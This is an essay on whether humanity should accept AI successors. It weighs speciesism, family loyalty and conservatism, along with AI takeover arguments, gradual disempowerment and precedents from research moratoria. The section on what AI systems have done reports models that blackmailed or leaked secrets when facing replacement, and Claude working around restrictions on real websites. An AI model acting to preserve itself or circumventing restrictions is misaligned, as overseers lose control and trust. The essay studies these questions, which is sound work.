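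Sauchelli suggests that, if computers can have the right kind of mind, a future with only such machines may be better for humanity than one in which *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no such machines. This confuses the survival of our kind with our own survival. A machine, like a stranger, could have a mind like yours without any connection to your mind. If a pandemic killed everyone and only humanlike machines remained, they might belong to our kind, but none of us would have survived. Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems belong to our kind, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

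Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to people that those who survive have human bodies. Sauchelli objects that there should be a good reason why this bodily kinship matters. A definition can't provide that reason. People can define "humanity" to include machines or exclude them, but they would still have to decide whether they may favour biological humans over machines.

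### The charge of speciesism

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. The word comes from the debate over animals. Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them.
2. Species, like race or sex, does not make an interest matter more or less.
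3. Many animals have an interest in not suffering.
4. So their suffering counts as much as equally bad human suffering.

The argument extends to machines. If a machine can suffer, its suffering counts as much as a human's. People may still treat it differently from one another where its interests differ from theirs. A pig has no interest in voting, and a machine might have no interest in staying switched on overnight. Singer also thinks it is more serious to kill a being that is aware of itself as existing over time. He calls such a being a person. By that definition, a machine with this awareness would be a person, but a newborn baby would not.

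Equal consideration gives less support to replacement than Page's remark suggests. A machine that is never built has no interests, so deciding not to build it doesn't ignore anyone's interests. A duty to create successors requires a further premise, such as the total view, on which extra happy lives make the world better. Page instead added a prediction, which a person can doubt without being prejudiced against anyone. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him calling digital life a "desirable next step" for the cosmos and predicting that things will almost certainly go well as long as people don't restrain digital minds.

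Once conscious machines exist, however, equal consideration becomes very demanding. If there were 80 billion of them, each with as much at stake as a human being, their interests would outweigh those of eight billion humans by ten to one in any contest over resources. Giving human interests five times the weight would not be enough, and because machines would be easy to copy, their numbers could eventually outweigh any multiplier. Anyone who wants humanity to keep its place therefore needs a right or a loyalty that doesn't weaken as the number of machines grows.

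In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that the phrase "full moral status" puts humans at the top of the scale, and he asks whether anything could rank higher. Singer's principle of equal consideration doesn't imply that one machine could matter more than one person. Someone who gives a superior machine's pain more weight than the same pain in a person violates it, as a speciesist does.

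People who defend favouring humans may be trying to justify refusing to create successors, refusing to yield to them, or being indifferent to their interests. Each of these positions needs a different argument.

### Williams and the benevolent aliens

In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006 after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that critics of speciesism misunderstand what people are doing when they put humans first. In his view, these people are treating humans as mattering more *to us*, not claiming that humans have any special importance in the universe. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could matter a great deal or very little. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking how self-aware the victims are.

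Williams argues that favouring humans differs from racism, even though a racist could also say that his own race matters more to him. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely thought it enough to say "he's black". They supported the system with false claims about the intelligence or morals of black people. "It's a human being" works as a reason without such support. Williams also argues that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't ask us for a justification. A white man who thought this way about people of other races would already be prejudiced.

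This last difference would not apply to a conscious superintelligent machine, which could ask for a justification and argue its case better than we could argue ours. Williams accepted this point about intelligent visitors from space. He wrote that anyone who thought the only question was how to treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

Williams imagines that the alien visitors are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle. Others resist under the banner "Defend humanity", and he thinks they are appealing to a loyalty to their species that people already have. People don't ordinarily need to state this loyalty, because no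 other animal can appeal to a loyalty of its own.

Williams then supposes that the aliens conclude this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. A collaborator who objects can't be sure that his objection isn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left at this point.

The story supports refusing to yield to machines, even ones that would govern us kindly. It also supports refusing to create them, since people who may resist such rulers may surely decline to build them. But it doesn't justify ignoring machines' interests. Williams regards sympathy for other creatures as part of being humane, and objects only to the demand that we care equally about all suffering. He thinks anyone who really took in all the world's suffering, even for a moment, would want to annihilate the planet.

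His approach also avoids a problem with basing humanity's priority on its intelligence, which is that a superintelligence may then take priority over humans. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar argument, that if people may eat animals because animals are less intelligent, much cleverer visitors may eat people. Williams mentions one possible reply, that priority depends on reaching a certain level of understanding rather than on having the most.

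Williams's final question is less effective against someone who sincerely answers "the machines". Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who objected that the argument relies on a disputed theory about reasons. On that theory, people have a reason to do something only if it connects with something they already care about, so species loyalty gives reasons only to people who already feel it. Savulescu also objected that Williams underestimates how similar favouring humans is to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

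Loyalty to one's own kind could also justify machines in favouring machines. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) distinguish *species-relativism*, the view that all individuals should put their own species first, from *species-absolutism*, the view that even non-humans should put humans first. They cite Williams for the relativist view. If that view extends to machines, then machines should put machines first. The principle does people no harm while the only other species are animals such as cows, but it would be dangerous to teach to a superintelligence.

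### Family

Nina Panickssery, who wrote the post about chimpanzees raising llamas, compares humanity to a family. She concedes that a definition of value that required biological bodies would be hard to justify, but says this misses her point. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she would not kill or sterilize her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She has the same kind of preference for her species, and thinks biology gave it to her.

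Her example involves more than partiality, because it would also be wrong to kill or sterilize a family of strangers to make room for happier people. A better test leaves out the violence. Suppose a couple can either have a baby or spend the same money and years raising a conscious robot that would have a better life. Most people would probably think that the couple may have the baby without having to prove that it will be happier. That supports refusing to create successors.

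But parents may favour their own child largely because of their relationship. Nobody has such a relationship with eight billion strangers, let alone people who will live in 10,000 years. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may feel closer to it than to strangers in another country. Appealing to biology doesn't do much to justify favouring humans either, since people also have a natural urge to hurt their rivals, and most try to resist it.

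Racial partiality is the most serious problem for the comparison. A white separatist may say that his race is an extended family and that he naturally prefers his own kind. If he makes no false claims about anyone else, Williams's account of racism doesn't apply to him.

A defender of Panickssery can answer that racial differences are not deep. People of every race have the same kind of body, go through childhood, expect to die and can have children together, while a machine might share none of this. This is plausible, but it justifies favouring humans by their shared way of life rather than their species. A machine that grew up in a family and expected to die would then have some claim to belong.

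A defender can also say that partiality is acceptable only within limits. A mother may read to her own son and not to the neighbour's, but if she is a judge, she may not acquit him because he is her son. Racists exceed those limits by denying people things they have a claim to, such as a job or a vote, but a machine that nobody has built has no claim to anything.

A policy can be prejudiced even if it deprives no unborn being of anything. A government that paid only white couples to have children would be racist, because it would insult and disadvantage people of other races who were already alive. As long as there are no conscious machines, deciding not to create them insults nobody. Once some exist, people who want to ban new ones will need a better reason, such as danger or the risk of suffering, than a preference for their own kind.

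The comparison with family loyalty helps less with the question of whether humans should yield to machines. A family may keep its home, but not claim the whole town while others go without. If conscious machines already existed, family loyalty would justify humans keeping a decent share of the world's resources, but probably not all of them.

Panickssery makes an exception for slow change. She could accept descendants as different from us as we are from apes, provided that each generation came from the last and endorsed what came next. But if 20 generations each endorsed becoming a little more like machines, they might end up much like the successors she rejects. She objects to replacement, and has little to say against people gradually becoming machines.

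She also doesn't expect her preference for her own family to give anyone else a reason to favour them, but she expects most people to share her wish that the species continue. On this account, an engineer who prefers machines hasn't made a mistake, but he has no right to impose his preference on others.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. If you cheerfully destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the first as a mere container for value. Cohen's reason for keeping things, which does not require any loyalty to them, is that people can value something as the particular thing it is.

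The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* gives two further grounds for the bias. One is that some things matter because of their relationship to particular people, as a wedding ring does. The other is that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape them, which is close to Sandel's idea about gifts.

Cohen's argument applies well to Shiller's proposal, because Shiller would replace something valuable with something better. It also partly answers the reversal test, a test for people who favour the present state of things without a reason, because Cohen admits to the bias and gives a reason for it.

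He does not say how strong it should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him telling readers not to expect him to say how far this truth should prevail over others it conflicts with. That is a serious gap if machines would make the world three times as good, as in the worked example for Shiller's argument.

If the bias protects the human species as a single valuable thing, 100 million people living on 1% of the world's resources would be enough to preserve it, and machines could have the rest. To justify humans keeping more, a conservative has to value things that such a small population would lose, such as most of today's cities, languages and religions. Valuing these things is in the spirit of Cohen's view, but people replace them all the time, and few think that Italians should have kept speaking Latin.

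Someone who wants the best outcome may be able to explain the statue without bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that historical significance might be valuable for its own sake. The old statue would then be worth more than its appearance suggests. Humanity's long history would likewise add to its value, but sufficiently good machines could still outweigh it.

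Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations of Cohen's intuition and prefers one that he calls "object-affecting". It resembles the person-affecting view in that destroying a statue is a loss for that statue, while failing to make a better one is not a loss for anything. This supports people who would rather not create successors at humanity's expense, but gives them no objection to successors who would live alongside humanity and destroy nothing.

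Cohen's view gives even less support to people who would ignore machines. Once built, a conscious machine would be an existing valuable thing. A consistent follower of Cohen would object to deleting it to make room for a better model or a happier human being. If machines had already replaced humanity, the same follower would have a reason to protect them from anyone who wanted to bring humans back in their place.

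### What people say they would accept

Caviola and colleagues ran six studies with 2,217 participants, who had to decide which of two individuals in urgent need to help. Some choices were between a human and a chimpanzee with unusual mental abilities, and others involved extraterrestrials. Most participants put the human first even when the other individual was equally or more capable. They gave some weight to mental ability, but more when judging animals than humans. Many thought every species should put its own members first, while some seemed to think humans were simply worth more.

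These results suggest that most people would not give up humanity's place to machines just because the machines were cleverer. They can't show whether this preference is a prejudice, since Singer never denied that it was common. They also concern choices between two individuals in danger, which are very different from choices between two futures.

But many people don't want to ignore machines' interests. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports Americans' views in 2023 on how people should treat a language model if one developed the capacity to suffer. About 68% agreed that people must not cause it unnecessary suffering, 57% that they must pay more attention to its welfare, and 50% that they must respect its personhood.

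Some would also give AI a good deal of control. Beliefnet describes a poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, in which 41% supported giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy decisions and 49% strongly opposed it. 35% would put an AI in charge of the world's largest militaries, though the stated purpose was to reduce deaths in war, which may have raised support. These voters might give Williams's aliens similar authority, but they did not say they would let the aliens remove them.

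In *Superintelligence survey* (2017), which accompanied his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark came closer to asking about replacement. He invited people to choose among 12 possible futures. In one of those described in the book, AIs replace humans, who accept them as worthy descendants. The first 14,866 respondents were all volunteers, so their preferences are a poor guide to the public's.

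Polls about safety, such as the one in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), don't show whether people would accept a safe successor either. People who would welcome one and people who would reject any successor could both want developers to wait for proof of safety. To tell the two groups apart, pollsters would have to describe happy, conscious machines and a painless end to *Homo sapiens*, and avoid the word "humanity".

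## How well the claims about human survival are supported

Whether people should accept artificial successors is a pressing question only if machines are likely to displace people. Three predictions need separate evidence: that a superintelligence would kill everyone, that people would gradually lose influence to machines, and that machines will replace humanity whatever anyone does. The best-known defenders of the first prediction reject the third, since they want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

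### The argument that everyone would die

Those defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that helped to found research on AI alignment. Simplified, the argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) goes:

1. Training an AI to succeed at hard tasks gives it goals.
2. Developers can't choose those goals precisely, so a superintelligence would want things that conflict with what people want.
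3. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the superintelligence would try to take control.
4. It would succeed, and people would not survive its success.
5. Developers would get no second try.
6. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

In this argument, an AI can have a goal without having feelings. A chess program lays traps and defends its pieces, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this wanting to win. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that they never show why a capable AI must want things. The reviewer later partly conceded the point because of an experiment in which AI models made favourable judgements about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when told that such judgements would bring punishment. The models were apparently acting on expected consequences, though that is less than having a lasting goal. In any case, companies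 are deliberately building agents that pursue goals, because such agents are useful.

It is harder to show that the goals would conflict with ours. Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, but nobody can predict its behaviour from them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who reproduced but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus replies that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test a model and change it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that models learn from texts full of competing values, so they are unlikely to have one overriding goal. That makes a machine that sacrifices everything to produce paperclips less plausible. The argument is less reassuring about extinction, because people also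 have many values and have still wiped out other species, often without meaning to.

A machine whose only aim was to calculate more digits of pi would have reason to acquire more computers and to avoid being switched off. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that randomly chosen desires produce only a bias toward such choices, not a guarantee. The bias Gallow finds is toward preserving one's desires and keeping one's options open, which is still a reason to avoid being switched off. But a machine could find power useful without trying to seize all of it. Most people would like more money, but few try to overthrow the government to get it, because they would probably fail and lose what they have. The argument that a machine would try to seize power therefore has to assume that the machine expects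 to succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity as easily as a modern army would beat cavalry from 1825, because it could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody had foreseen. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies and biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could check everything a stronger system wrote. Billions of other capable AI agents might also oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to cooperate with one another and exclude people, but that is likely only if developers have failed to align nearly all of them.

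A victorious machine might also leave people alive. Transformer's *Book Review* criticizes the book for not explaining why humans keep monkeys around. We may do so because we care about monkeys a little and don't need all of their forests, and a machine might have no such reasons to keep us. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) point out in *Extinction of the human species* that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A machine that merely neglected people might not do this, unless it also covered the Earth with power plants, as the one in the book does.

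Much depends on whether developers could correct their mistakes. Adler notes in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares consider alignment possible. They think it would take many attempts, however, and that the first failure with a superintelligence would be the last. They compare tests on weaker systems to tests on Earth for a spacecraft that has to survive near Mars. Kraus asks why they expect a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to kill everyone. William MacAskill, in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects three to five years of progress in one year once AI fully automates AI research. He gives a much larger jump a 10 to 20% chance, which makes relying on gradual progress risky.

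The book's story can be roughly checked against real events. It starts with an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a world without serious safety testing or regulation. Kraus found that combination unrealistic. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and by then companies and governments had endorsed outside evaluation. Kraus was right that safety would be getting attention, but this doesn't show that the tests would catch a dangerous system.

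Someone who is 80% sure of each of the first five steps, assuming the earlier ones, should be only 33% sure of the conclusion. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, they would have to be about 99% sure of each step. Yudkowsky has warned that people who split a claim into stages tend to give each stage too low a probability, because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. But the objections leave room for far more than 1% doubt at several steps, and Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. MIRI itself makes a weaker claim than the book's title, calling extinction "the most likely outcome" if superintelligence comes soon.

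Some dangers remain even if this argument is doubtful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also covers harmful use by people, failures inside organizations and hasty deployment under competition, none of which requires a machine with hostile intentions.

### What AI systems have done so far

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested 16 models from several companies in roles at fictional firms. Models sometimes blackmailed an executive or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or when their instructions conflicted with the firm's new direction. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options. The results therefore show that models can act this way in such conditions, but not how often they would in real work.

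Real systems provided evidence in 2026. Besides the OpenAI test in which agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

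These incidents support the claim that developers can't fully choose how their systems behave. When a model treats a restriction as an obstacle, it does on a small scale what instrumental convergence predicts. The incidents also show that attempts to contain AI sometimes fail. But a model that gets around a block to finish an assignment may have no goal beyond it, whereas the argument for extinction depends on a model that keeps gathering power. The incidents are also weak evidence about who would win a serious conflict, because people could still cut the systems off in these cases.

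An optimist can point out that these failures served as warnings before anything terrible happened. Larger warnings may follow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Some of the forecasters expected such events to lead to safeguards before a far worse one happened.

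### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that superintelligence is coming. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. They expect laws, habits and institutions to slow AI down in the same way. They also argue that power matters more than intelligence, and that audits, monitoring and limited permissions can keep AI under control even if nobody solves alignment.

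Recent progress has weakened parts of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor thought there were few real-world mental tasks at which AI could far outperform trained people. They predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform them at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so this result doesn't refute the prediction, but the prediction now seems much less likely to hold. Adoption also isn't slow at AI companies, which increasingly use AI to build AI, so a dangerous system could appear there long before most hospitals had adopted its predecessors.

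Their other premises have held up better. A machine that needs factories must still get someone to build them, no matter how intelligent it is. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that anyone has shown AI progress to be self-sustaining. Their confidence in ordinary methods of control is harder to assess. The incidents of 2026 count against it, but companies responded with ordinary measures, such as cutting off internet access.

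### Displacement without an attack

Humanity could also lose its place without any machine attacking it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument is roughly this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create.
2. AI will do more and more of this better and more cheaply.
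3. Firms and states that go on relying on people will lose to rivals that don't.
4. So institutions will need people less and serve them less.
5. Votes, property and consumer choice won't reliably make up for this, because the same institutions shape them.
6. So people could permanently lose control of their future, and perhaps eventually their means of survival.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, whose governments have less need to please taxpayers.

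Suppose machines run 1% of an economy and their part grows by 20% a year, while the part that people run grows by 3%. After 30 years the two parts are about equal. After 60 years people run only about 1% of the economy, although their part is nearly six times its original size. People are no poorer on average, and there has been no conflict. But machines could now outbid people for land and energy, and a government could easily manage without its human taxpayers.

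Critics mostly attack the fifth step. If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, people can ask them to warn of lost influence and to bargain on their behalf. People who own shares can stay rich without working. Oil doesn't always corrupt a state, since Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. Kulveit has compared some of these replies to a shell game, because people who worry about the economy rely on the state to fix it, while people who worry about the state rely on culture. Faithful machines could also make the problem worse by serving only a few people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that an aligned AI with general human-level abilities would give whoever controlled it an unparalleled concentration of power.

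The displacement claim needs fewer assumptions than the extinction claim, because no machine has to plan a takeover or defeat anyone. The incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe are also familiar. The claim that the loss would be permanent is weaker. Voters could tax machines or reserve some offices for humans while they still had the power to do so. Also, no society has yet had most of its members stop being economically useful, so the outcome is unknown. Experts have some concern about the political part of the argument. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

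### Evolution and competition

Sutton thinks that succession is inevitable, and people who agree with him often appeal to evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who wants to prevent this outcome, argues that AI systems differ from one another, developers copy the successful ones, and competition may reward systems that act on their own and gain influence. But people still control much of the environment that determines which traits selection favours. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by choosing which animals to breed. If customers and regulators reject AI systems that resist correction, selection will favour obedient ones, although it may also favour ones that only seem obedient.

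Evolution doesn't reliably reward intelligence either. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) points out that horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and that mass extinctions haven't preferentially spared intelligent species. Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species that has it, and that even a well-aligned machine would inherit this weakness. This is a good argument against the view that history leads toward ever greater intelligence. It offers little reassurance about human survival over the next century, because a species can exterminate its competitors before dying out itself.

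Competition between companies and countries is a better reason to expect succession. A developer who expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway may see no point in stopping alone. But this applies only while competitors can't make an agreement they trust and still think superintelligence is worth having, so succession is not inevitable. People who insist that it is may even help bring it about by persuading each developer that the others will never stop.

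### What researchers and forecasters expect

Calling replacement inevitable means giving it a probability of 100%, but most experts give much lower figures even for broader dangers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In a 2022 tournament, the institute had asked about extinction itself, and the participants included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

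| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress to 2030 is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress to 2030 is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
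| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The estimates behind these medians vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 researchers' mean was 16.2%, more than three times their median, because a minority gave very high figures. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave estimates of at least 10%, depending on the question's wording.

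The 2023 survey question also combined two different outcomes, human extinction and displacement by machines. A researcher who was certain that machines would displace people and that nobody would die should have answered 100%. The survey therefore can't show how likely researchers think each outcome is on its own.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the survey framed its question. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's organizer, defends the method. The invitation didn't mention risk, 15% of those contacted took part, and researchers who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, but it is also a reason to give the figure less weight, since many respondents had hardly considered the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree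 on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety.

People who choose to attend a discussion of the danger are no more representative. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the talk. Asking language models doesn't help either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the researchers' question, and the middle 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied much less than people's do, probably because the models had learned from the same published polls.

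O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) think that asking for probabilities conceals how uncertain researchers are. In mid-2024 they asked 4,260 researchers to name their single greatest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. But a person can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Opinion may also have changed since 2024. Sandle (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

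More information about present systems might not settle the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI to compare the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

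### Why nobody can count

Individual estimates range even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of above 95% from Yudkowsky, 10 to 25% from Amodei and 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, while LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero. Klainerman cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years unless governments regulate AI or developers slow down together. In 2020, Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents this as a chance of extinction, but Ord also counted futures in which people survive without hope of recovery.

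All of these are statements of belief. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned and many haven't. There is no comparable record for estimating the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody has built one yet, humanity has never died out, and nobody would survive to record an extinction.

Estimates of the risk from natural dangers can at least draw on a long record. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a calculation, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000, or about one in 8,700 per century. That record can't be used to estimate the risk from a machine that did not exist during that time.

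Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the same forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy on the tests is a reason to take their views on the speed of progress seriously, but it doesn't show whether they are right about what a superintelligence would do.

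The remaining disagreement about the risk is large enough to change what people should do. In Bostrom's timing model, with the real death rate and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, immediate launch is best if the risk is below about 6%. Launching immediately would therefore be best under the experts' 2022 estimate of 3%, but MacAskill's range of 1 to 10% extends to both sides of the threshold, so either launching or waiting could be best.

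## Whether limits on research hold

Waiting is an option only if people can make a limit last. Those who think replacement is inevitable expect that someone will always go ahead with the research. But biologists have held back from several kinds of research since the 1970s, and their limits have held better than that view predicts.

| Limit | Who set it | How they enforced it | How long it lasted | What ended or broke it |
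|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | A committee of American scientists | Reputation only | About seven months | The Asilomar conference replaced it with safety rules |
| No research on human embryos after 14 days | Scientific bodies, then Britain's Parliament (1990) and other legislatures | Licences, funding rules and, in some countries, prison | Since 1990 in British law | No known breach, but an international scientific society relaxed its own rule in 2021 |
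| Bans on reproductive cloning | Dozens of governments, mostly after 1997 | Criminal law in many countries | Still in force | No confirmed breach |
| Bans on heritable gene editing | Many governments and scientific bodies | Criminal law, medical regulation and funding rules | Still in force | He Jiankui broke China's rules in 2018 |
| Pause on gain-of-function research | The US government | It withheld federal money | October 2014 to December 2017 | The government replaced it with case-by-case review |
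| Calls not to build mirror bacteria | Scientists, since December 2024 | Voluntary restraint | Two years so far | No known breach |

### How the six limits fared

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Michigan Public (2025) reports that they feared added genes might turn laboratory bacteria into new pathogens, and Quartz mentions a fear of causing cancer. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until somebody had evaluated the dangers. As far as anyone knows, all of their colleagues complied.

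It helped that the pause had an obvious end. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* describes how more than a hundred scientists, lawyers and journalists met in California in February 1975 to discuss whether to lift the pause. Scientists favored governing themselves, partly to avoid a patchwork of federal laws. They agreed to contain each experiment as strictly as its estimated danger required. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding.

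In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the gene for rat insulin broke those rules by using a piece of carrier DNA before the institutes had certified it. The rules did not bind privately funded companies. Over the following years the institutes relaxed them, because the experiments had proved much safer than people had feared. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for a short pause followed by regulation than for a ban.

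The 14-day limit has lasted much longer. At about that age an embryo shows the first trace of a body axis, and after it the embryo can no longer split into twins. For the first 25 years of the British law, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and, to their credit, stopped because of the rule. But once researchers could break the rule, people also began trying to change it. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket prohibition, and Britain's regulator has since proposed a limit of 28 days.

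Cloning bans have faced even less pressure. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few people want a cloned child badly enough to accept such odds. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned child, but it never offered proof.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that he had edited twin girls in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules already forbade this, and he had used forged ethics papers. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not report him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China strengthened its criminal law. Nobody else is known to have done the same. But commercial interest is growing, and in 2025 an American company announced it had raised about $30 million for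 research on editing embryos.

The gain-of-function pause worked only through federal funding. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. It did not apply to private or foreign laboratories, and officials exempted some of the projects it did cover.

Think Global Health reports that, to its contributors' knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Many of the molecules of life could come in left- and right-handed forms, but natural cells build their proteins and DNA from one form only. A mirror bacterium, which does not exist yet, would be built from the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognize it. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the scientists who called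 for a halt describe themselves as "passionate defenders" of free research.

According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, participants at a 2025 conference declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. Like the Statement on Superintelligence, this puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build the technology. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on misuse.

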